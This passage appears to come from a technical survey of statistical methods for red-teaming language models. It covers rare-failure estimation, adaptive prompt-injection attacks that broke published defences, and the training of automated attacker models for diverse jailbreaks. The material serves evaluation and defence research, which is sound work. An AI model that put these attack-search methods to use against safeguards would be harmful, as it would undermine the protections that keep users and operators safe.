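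Rules that favour sparse or risky regions can distort the forecast the other way. If a risk-weighted set contains ten times as many of the worst prompts as a random sample would, its highest score actually corresponds to a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The fitted line then gives 0.26 for 1 in 100,000, which is the correct value for 1 in a million.

If the team drew prompts at random with known, unequal probabilities, it could correct the frequencies by weighting each prompt, but herding doesn't provide such probabilities. A team that herds most of its test set can still fit the line to a random holdout, though with 250 random prompts the lowest frequency it can observe is 1 in 250.

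### Importance sampling

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly takes a lot of replies. If $e(x)$ is 0.0001, 100 replies have a 1% chance of including a failure. Importance sampling draws the replies from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. It then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce that reply:

$$\hat e(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, f(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q,$$

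where $p$ is now the original model's distribution over replies and $f(y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

Suppose a model can fail on a prompt in two ways. It may comply at once, or it may refuse and then comply anyway. The table gives invented probabilities for two proposals:

| Reply | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
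|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.00008 |
| Refuses, then complies | 0.00008 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 8 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.75 | not needed | 0.74999 | not needed |

With the good proposal, 100 replies contain about 25 failures, and the estimate is $25 \times 0.0004 / 100 = 0.0001$, which is correct. Its typical error is 17%. Direct sampling would need about 333,000 replies to be that accurate.

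The poor proposal also produces about 25 failures in 100 replies, but nearly all are of the first type, so the estimate is usually 0.00002, five times too low. About one batch in 1,000 also contains a failure of the second type, whose weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The average over many batches is still correct, but the variance is more than six times that of direct sampling. In a typical batch every failure has the same weight, so the result looks stable.

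*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It splits the variance of the estimate into one part that shrinks as the proposal fails more often and another that grows when the proposal produces the wrong mix of failures. The testing team can observe how often the proposal fails but can't be sure about the mix, because the failures that would reveal the problem are missing from its sample.

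### Proposals from less-aligned versions of the model

Angell and colleagues draw replies from an altered version of the tested model that is more likely to answer harmfully. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can blend the altered version with the original or switch back to the original partway through a reply. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts, then apply them to every prompt.

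They report that 500 to 1,000 of these replies give estimates similar to those from 10,000 direct samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. However, at an elicitation probability of 0.0001, 10,000 direct samples contain only one failure on average. The comparison also left out prompts on which direct sampling found no failure. The evidence is therefore fairly good for probabilities of 0.001 and above, but weak below that.

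Estimates that need less compute make it practical to measure how much wording matters. In one test, another model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to disguise them. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability rose from about one in eight million to 0.28. The higher figure comes from the worst of the 25 rewordings, and an estimate as low as one in eight million is very uncertain, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A text embedding would probably place such rewordings close together, so these shifts are direct evidence against assuming that similar prompts have similar elicitation probabilities.

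Angell and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They estimated $e(x)$ for a random 30% of the reworded requests and used these estimates to predict the highest $e(x)$ among the remaining 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that the highest probability among $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The predictions matched the measured values well, but the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups, which made this an easier test than predicting results for new requests.

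Yang and colleagues train a proposal for each event by adjusting a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in 10 to 50 tokens of text. These events are unrelated to safety, but researchers can calculate their probabilities accurately down to one in a billion, which makes the comparison much more reliable than one based on counting failures.

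For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the method needed over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the computation used to train the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15.

More complicated events gave much smaller savings. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, the best saving was 35-fold. When they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. For an ordered event with probability 0.0026, training the proposal made the method about 60 times less efficient than direct sampling. Harmful replies can take far more forms than three tokens can, so the 800-fold saving probably won't carry over to them.

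### Weighted ensembles

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a proposal distribution. Their method pauses at intervals to group similar partial replies, then copies some and drops others so that each group gets about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the replies' weights to compensate for the copying and dropping.

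Suppose 100 partial replies start with a weight of 0.01 each. After a few words, 98 look like refusals and 2 look like the start of a harmful answer. The method then runs 50 continuations from each group. Each continuation of a refusal weighs $0.98/50 = 0.0196$, and each continuation of a harmful-looking reply weighs $0.02/50 = 0.0004$. If 5 of the 50 harmful-looking continuations end as failures and none of the refusals do, the estimated failure rate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$.

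The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the replies, but poor groups make it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With groups based on the model's internal activations early in the reply and on a toxicity score later, the method was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. It was 0.4 times as efficient with the toxicity score alone and 0.2 times as efficient with random groups.

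Even in the best case, the estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation about 1.6 times the true rate. The average of many runs was accurate, but a team that ran the method once could easily be off severalfold.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method was on average more accurate than Angell and colleagues' with 1,024 samples. But in two of the three reported categories, where the model failed on 2.6% and 3.8% of replies, direct sampling would have had a typical error of 16% to 19%, about the same as the variation between the ensemble's runs. In the third category, where the model failed on 0.25% of replies, the ensemble's runs varied by 27%, compared with an expected 62% for direct sampling.

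Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the old samples. The change raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. The two methods with proposals then underestimated the rate by about 60%, because their proposals rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures. The ensembles with activation-based groups were within about 2% of the true rate. This matters for red-teaming because teams often revise their grading instructions after reading some replies.

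### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often want to know whether safety training made a particular failure rarer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give the example of a model writing code to compare two secret tokens. An ordinary equality check can leak information through its running time, so they fine-tuned the model to use a secure comparison instead. The original and fine-tuned models typically both show no failures in 2,000 replies each. Measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand replies.

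ALE uses the token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models to define a series of distributions in which the failure becomes steadily more common. It scans the series with ungraded replies to find a point where failures are frequent but their rate hasn't levelled off. The team then grades 1,024 replies from that point to measure the failure rate there, and uses the token probabilities of the failing replies to calculate how quickly the rate changes along the series. ALE extends this trend back to both models to estimate their failure rates.

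For instance, suppose 12% of the graded replies fail, and each step towards the fine-tuned model divides the rate by five. If the fine-tuned model is five steps away, its estimated failure rate is $0.12/5^5$, or about 0.004%.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, all from versions of Qwen3-8B. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, including rates of a few in 100,000. The ungraded scan added roughly 1,700 to 2,600 replies per case on average. All the tasks were short pieces of code with automatic checks for failure, which largely avoids grader mistakes.

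They also applied importance sampling to the same graded replies. The table gives six of the twelve results for whole functions. The first column is the share of the model's known failures whose exact code also appeared among the graded failures. The last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the estimate matches the count.

| Known failures covered | Directly measured rate | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling |
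|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The first two rows show both errors from the earlier example with two types of failure. Importance sampling gives an estimate 77 times too low in one row and 11 times too high in the other, where a rare failure has a huge weight. Extrapolation does better in both because it needs only the trend, not every type of failure. But the trend may bend on the way back, as it seems to have done in the third and fifth rows. A team can't calculate the first column without already knowing the rare failures, so it can't tell which estimate to trust. Comparing the two still helps, because a large gap means at least one is wrong.

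### Estimating rare prompts through activations

Most of these sampling methods use a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare prompts instead. They used models with one, two and four layers that always choose the most likely next token, and estimated how often a random input would produce a given token. They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

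Importance sampling over inputs, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, did best. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the rate without finding a failing input, using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input.

One of their methods splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,000 inputs give about four billion artificial combinations. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of one in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the failure has a probability of one in a million, and the method can estimate this even if no input had both unusual values. If the two values tend to occur together, the true rate is higher than the estimate.

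*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of easier thresholds. If one activation in ten passes each of six successive thresholds, the overall probability is one in a million. After each threshold, the method copies the activations that passed and moves the copies slightly, so it always has enough to continue. It samples these activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so any error in the tail of that distribution carries over to the estimate.

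When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A team screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias. Both methods are still far from practical red-teaming, since the experiments used random strings of tokens and defined a "failure" as a single token.

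### What a budget of 500 replies can buy

Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it can require 500 graded replies to estimate an elicitation probability of around 0.0001 for one prompt, which is the whole budget of the team with 100,000 prompts. Estimating $e(x)$ this way for 500 random prompts would take 250,000 replies. A team can do this only if it trusts an automated grader or, like Jones and colleagues, measures the probability of specific harmful sentences instead of grading replies. The second option takes little work but misses every harmful reply with different wording.

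Most of these methods also need access that outside testers rarely have. Angell and colleagues' method and Yang and colleagues' method need the model's weights, and ALE needs full token probabilities from two versions of the model. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies can still sample repeatedly and extrapolate from the ten highest scores. But with 100 replies per prompt, the smallest nonzero elicitation probability the tester can record is 0.01. The fit works only if at least ten of the random prompts each produce a failure, either because they fail that often or by chance.

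## What happens when an adversary searches for prompts?

A test set that closely matches the pool can give an accurate failure rate for ordinary use without showing how the model would fare under attack. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, can write it from scratch, and can use the model's earlier replies to improve it.

### From the average to the maximum

The norm-times-MMD bound limits only the error in an average. If the MMD is 0.01 and $f$ is zero on every selected prompt, the average of $f$ over the pool is at most $0.01\,\|f\|$, but its value at some other prompt $x$ can be as high as

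$$\|f\|\sqrt{k(x,x) - k_S(x)^\top K_S^{-1} k_S(x)},$$

where $K_S$ is the table of similarities between the selected prompts and $k_S(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each of them. For a Gaussian kernel, the square root is close to 1 when $x$ is unlike all the selected prompts. The maximum can then be about a hundred times the limit on the average, and lowering the MMD doesn't directly reduce it.

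Real models can also have a low average failure rate and a severe weakness. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, each with a rule that the defending model had to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule in 7.9% of all contests. But in one scenario, where it had to protect a secret, it broke the rule in 9 of 15 contests, and in 38 of 60 when they repeated the test later. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 47 of 60 contests in a different scenario, about accepting a paper, where Opus failed in none. An attacker would therefore choose the scenario to suit the model.

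Attackers can also use prompts outside the pool. The target distribution $p$ gives those prompts no weight, so the model's behaviour on them affects neither $\mathbb{E}_p[f]$ nor the MMD. The team's pool has $10^5$ prompts, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Extreme-value forecasts predict a maximum only over a stated number of draws from $p$.

A log of past attacks is a useful target for herding because it contains prompts that attackers really used, but which prompts work depends on the model and its defences. The attackers' distribution should therefore be written $q_M$, where $M$ is the defended model. After a fix turns $M$ into $M'$, attackers move to $q_{M'}$, while a set herded from the old log still matches $q_M$.

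Two experiments by Jain and colleagues show how much this matters. In the first, they replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of three models. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the model the sequence had originally beaten and in 11.8% on the other two. In the second, they added one paragraph to the defending models' instructions and ran new attacks. Successes fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Two scenarios went from a combined 23 successes to none, while the secret-protection scenario stayed at 18, so its share of all successes rose from 16% to 26%. A set herded to match the old successes would draw about a fifth of its prompts from the two scenarios where attacks no longer worked.

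### Can a dense enough test set bound the maximum?

If $f$ is smooth, a test set with a prompt near every possible input does bound the maximum. Let $f$ be a harm score or elicitation probability between 0 and 1, and suppose it is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant $L$ and all prompts $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, d(x,y).$$

If every prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a selected prompt, then

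$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} f(x) + L\varepsilon.$$

The bound holds because moving from the worst prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ to the nearest selected prompt lowers the score by at most $L\varepsilon$. It covers prompts that nobody has written yet and doesn't depend on the attacker's distribution.

The difficulty is the number of test prompts. Suppose the embeddings fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each selected prompt covers a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which has a fraction $\varepsilon^d$ of the volume, so covering everything takes at least $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ prompts. With $L = 1$, the minimum numbers are:

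| Dimensions | Maximum known to within 0.5 | Maximum known to within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $10^{10}$ |
| 20 | 1 million | $10^{20}$ |
| 384 | $4 \times 10^{115}$ | $10^{384}$ |

In 384 dimensions, a single prompt at the centre of the unit ball is within a distance of 1 of every point in the ball. Even with the best possible set of 500 prompts, some point is at least 0.98 from the nearest prompt, and with all 100,000 prompts in the pool, some point is still at least 0.97 away. Greedy k-centre keeps $\varepsilon$ small for the pool, but it doesn't limit the distance to prompts outside the pool.

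Even if real prompts occupy only ten dimensions, 500 prompts are too few for the weaker bound in the table. An attacker can also write text unlike anything in ordinary use.

Assuming $L = 1$ is also optimistic. *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) points out that changing the word order or adding a few characters can considerably change how harmful a reply is. If two prompts have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99, and their scores are 0 and 1, then $L$ is at least about 7.1. In ten dimensions, finding the maximum score to within 0.5 would then take at least 300 billion prompts instead of 1,024. If two prompts have the same embedding but different scores, no value of $L$ works.

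The covering bound is therefore practical only when the system severely restricts its inputs, for example to a form with a few menus. In that case, the team could probably test every input anyway.

### Success rates on static and adaptive tests

A static prompt set tests every model and defence with the same attacks. In an adaptive search, the attacker sees how the defended model responds and revises the next attempt. Many recent comparisons concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

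*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke twelve published defences. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

Results from 2026 show the same tendency, with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest static and adaptive attacks on each of seven defences. With Qwen3-4B as the defended model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from the choice of test cases, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that He and colleagues had picked for being vulnerable.

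*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) matches static and adaptive tests more closely. Both tests used harmful requests from HarmBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The static prompts were adversarial versions of the requests, prepared in advance. The two adaptive attacks had a fixed number of queries for each request.

| Defence | Static prompts | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
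|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| DRIFT | 16.6% | 79.7% | 50.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 was the second-best defence on the static prompts and the worst against the first adaptive attack. A team choosing among the four older defences from the static results would have picked the wrong one for either adaptive attack. Self-Evolving Defense came first in every column, but it also adapts, by writing new rules after each harmful failure.

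The same study left two newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of its static comparison because static attacks almost never succeeded on them, even with no defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded against the same undefended models 16% to 30% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for prompt injections, also found that its static attack worked on undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so every defence on that model looked nearly perfect. Adaptive search raised success to substantial levels against most of the defences that had stopped the static attack.

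Some of these increases come from having more attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, 15 independent attempts have a 14% chance of at least one success. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, success rates were 0% to 1% after one round and 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds, so repetition alone could explain much of that rise. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests (36%), and attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36. Zero successes in 36 contests is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%, which is still far below 36%.

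Adaptive attacks don't always do better than static ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. *APEX* (2026) reports that AutoDojo's search barely improved on the original attacks when the agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and omitted that setting from its adaptive tests for this reason. In AutoDojo's own results, the search sometimes did worse than the static attack, mostly against weak defences. A low adaptive success rate can therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the search was poor.

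### Search as an objective

Much of automated red-teaming trains one language model to write prompts for another. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacking model writes prompt $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the grader's average harm score for the replies. The simplest approach is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from an ordinary language model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the prompts readable. Without it, the objective is a weighted average of $R$, which is highest when all the weight is on the best prompt. If two unrelated prompts score 0.90 and 0.89, the optimal attacker never writes the second. With the penalty, the exact optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\lambda}$, which keeps both prompts. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust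 Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice, training often settles on a few similar prompts anyway.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured this collapse in *Stable-GFlowNet*. They collected 1,024 prompts from each method, tested them on a small model, and counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts with similar embeddings.

| Method | Attack success rate | Distinct attacks |
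|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reward maximisation with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming, a search over preset styles and topics | 66.1% | 33 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Reward maximisation and Stable-GFlowNet have almost the same attack success rate, but one found 3 distinct attacks and the other 134.

A common way to encourage variety is to add a diversity term to the reward, such as a penalty for a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts. *DiveR-CT* explains that this penalty loses its effect as earlier prompts accumulate. After 10,000 prompts, repeating an outlier changes its average similarity by at most about 0.0001, so the attacker can earn nearly the same novelty reward each time it repeats that prompt. *DiveR-CT* instead uses the average similarity to the $k$ nearest earlier prompts, which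 rises much more when the attacker repeats a prompt.

Herding also subtracts an average similarity, and each new pick changes that average by only about $1/T$. This doesn't cause the same problem, because herding picks the prompt with the highest score, however small the margin. In a trained attacker, the novelty signal shrinks relative to a harm reward that stays the same size.

DiveR-CT's harm threshold also helps keep the attacks varied. Replies that score 0.83 and 0.96 count equally if both exceed the threshold, so the higher score doesn't push the attacker to abandon the first kind of failure for the second.

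Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use a method whose form is much closer to herding. They train a series of attackers, and attacker $i$ gets the reward

$$\log p_M(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar\pi_{i-1}(x \mid y),$$

where $p_M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the tested model gives the unwanted reply $y$, and $\bar\pi_{i-1}$ is a weighted average of the earlier attackers. A prompt scores well if it produces the reply and the earlier attackers would rarely have written it. Like herding, the method is a variant of Frank-Wolfe, and step sizes of $1/i$ give all attackers equal weight. The difference is that success at producing the reply takes the place of similarity to a target, so the resulting prompts don't represent any pool.

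Li and colleagues tested the method on part of a public list of harmful requests. It succeeded on every request against Llama-3.1-8B and on 98% against Llama-3.3-70B. Training with the penalty on earlier attackers also produced more diverse prompts than the same training without it.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, try to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' version for red-teaming, the target is

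$$q(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad R(x) = h(x)^{1/\beta}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $h(x)$ is the toxicity score of the replies, averaged on a log scale, and $Z$ is the sum of $R$ over all possible prompts. The training loss for each prompt is

$$\left(\log \frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

which is zero for every prompt only when $\pi = q$. Two prompts with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89 would now appear almost equally often.

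This is distribution matching again, but the target depends on the tested model's failures. It resembles herding towards a risk-weighted target, with $h$ as the risk score and $p_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the pool. Here the score comes from the model's actual replies, and the attacker isn't restricted to existing prompts because $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives every token sequence a nonzero probability.

The balance between toxicity and naturalness is hard to set. Lee, Kim and colleagues list three generated prompts that are all grammatical and have nearly the same toxicity score. The target still gives the most natural one over $10^{26}$ times as much weight as the least natural. Their solution is to collect the prompts that exceed a threshold on both measures, then retrain the attacker to imitate all of them equally.

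$Z$ is also hard to estimate, because it is a sum over every possible prompt. Kwon and colleagues remove it by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

This change and two filters for unreliable rewards raised the number of distinct attacks from about 18 to 134. The extra variety also made the attacks more useful for training. After Kwon and colleagues trained the model to refuse the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they trained it to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, the earlier GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time.

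Even perfect proportional sampling can miss a rare kind of failure. If a million prompts exploit one weakness, 100 exploit another, and all have the same reward, only about one sample in 10,000 comes from the second group. Herding can also miss small clusters.

### Different wording, same strategy

Counting distinct embeddings can exaggerate how varied a set of attacks is. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, whose training already encourages varied text. With Qwen3-4B as the defended model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

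They then trained the defended model by reinforcement learning on each collection and tested it on 40 new tasks with three attacks it hadn't seen. The strongest attack succeeded on 19 tasks after training on PISmith's collection and on 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith, the attacker with the higher success rate, had produced the less robust model. The same happened in three of the four combinations of model and training method, and in the fourth the difference was a single task.

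To find out why, the researchers asked a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, without task-specific details. They grouped the descriptions into a small dictionary of strategies, and a grader scored from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explained attacks from a different source. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, it stagnated or drifted down after the early stages. Both attackers kept producing new wordings of a few strategies.

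PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for successful attacks that its dictionary can't explain. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. After the same reinforcement-learning training on its attacks, the strongest unseen attack succeeded on 8 of the 40 tasks for Qwen3-4B and 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10 and 11 after training on the earlier collections. PIPETTE's attacker also collected more attacks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, and a single success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that variety in strategy helps in a way that variety in wording doesn't.

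Names, account numbers and email addresses dominate the similarity between full attack texts, which is a problem for herding on text embeddings. Embedding descriptions of the attack strategies would work better, but a team can describe only the strategies it has already found.

### What a search misses

Different attackers find different failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the best single attacking model found 15 successful inputs against Opus, while three attacking models together found 25. Against Gemini, the figures were 24 and 53. The three models had three times the budget, and the combined count excluded only exact duplicates, so the extra inputs don't necessarily represent new weaknesses. The attacking models also sometimes refused to write an attack, a limitation that human testers don't share.

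Search can also exploit the grader's mistakes. Kwon and colleagues' classifier gave some meaningless text moderately high toxicity scores. When they trained GFlowNet attackers on that score alone, the attackers converged on such text and found no successful attacks. A search may therefore turn up the grader's mistakes more often than a random sample, which contains them at their natural frequency.

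A search that finds nothing can still be evidence of safety. Kaur compares the chance $q_1$ that a search succeeds against a model with elevated risk and the chance $q_0$ that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one unsuccessful search divides the odds by nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to provide as much evidence when the two failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, the unsuccessful search reduces the odds by only a third. These values are illustrative, and a team would need to run its search on models with known weaknesses to estimate the real ones.

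Finding a harmful reply by searching for prompts doesn't show how often ordinary users will see one. A prompt with a probability of $10^{-30}$ under $p$ adds at most $10^{-30}$ to the failure rate in ordinary use, but the failure still matters if an attacker could find the prompt.

The search's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, everyone used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but success rates differed by 23.3 percentage points between participants' attack programs and by 26.5 points between their defence programs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things. A search with 250 attempts per task and one with 15 can give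 very different rates for the same model.

### Searching near reference prompts

Proximity-constrained red-teaming combines a sample with a search. It starts from a set of reference prompts and looks for a harmful result close to each one. Nöther and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[R(T(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, T(x)) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every reference prompt } x,$$

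where $T$ modifies a prompt and $p$ is now the distribution of reference prompts. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change, so the search stays close to the topics and style of the reference set.

The same idea can be expressed with the failure indicator. Let

$$f_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} f(x').$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_p[f_\varepsilon]$ is the share of reference prompts that have a failing prompt within distance $\varepsilon$. It equals the ordinary failure rate when $\varepsilon$ is zero and the maximum under attack when $\varepsilon$ is large enough to reach every possible prompt. If 2% of reference prompts fail as written and 30% have a failing version within distance $\varepsilon$, the model's good behaviour depends heavily on wording.

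Nöther and colleagues tested their method on three models that are now very old: a version of GPT-2, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. It generally found more failures than other methods that stayed equally close to the reference prompts, but it found few failures close to the references on Llama-2-7B. Some prompts may have no failing version nearby, so the best possible success rate is unknown, and a search gives only a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_p[f_\varepsilon]$.

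The method also showed that Vicuna's safeguards failed more often on controversial and adult topics than on self-harm, terrorism or privacy. Many of the prompts it found contained typing errors or unrelated words, which Nöther and colleagues think a safe model should tolerate. They set $\varepsilon$ by hand, and the right value depends on how well embedding distance reflects a change in meaning.

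### Herding before and after a search

Herding could help choose which prompts a search starts from and which of its results to keep, but no published experiment appears to have tested it in either role.

A team could use kernel herding to choose reference prompts that represent the pool, then run a proximity-constrained search for the worst prompt near each one. If each search takes 20 graded replies, a budget of 500 replies covers only 25 references. If 30% of prompts in the pool have a failing version nearby, a random sample of 25 would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Herding could reduce this error if the search result depends mostly on the reference prompt's topic.

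For an unrestricted search, the starting points don't have to represent the pool. Beutel and colleagues take attack goals from existing datasets because the examples are varied, even though most of them don't work as attacks. Facility location or a risk-weighted target would be better for choosing starting points than herding towards the pool, and including some random ones would be a safeguard.

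After a search, a team might want a regression set, a small fixed collection of past attacks to rerun after each change to the model. Suppose 90% of PISmith's 7,132 attacks used one strategy and the rest used nine others. If the embedding separated the strategies and herding selected 200 attacks, about 180 would use the first strategy. If the target distribution gave all ten strategies equal weight, herding would select about 20 attacks for each. It would then choose varied examples within each strategy, which could help if a fix works for some wordings but not others.

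A regression set shows whether known weaknesses have returned, but it has to be run repeatedly. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same model, almost a third of the trials failed, so a single clean run could be luck. The attacks also had a low success rate on other models. If a team replaces its model, most of the old attacks may fail simply because they were fitted to the old one, so the team would need to run a new search.
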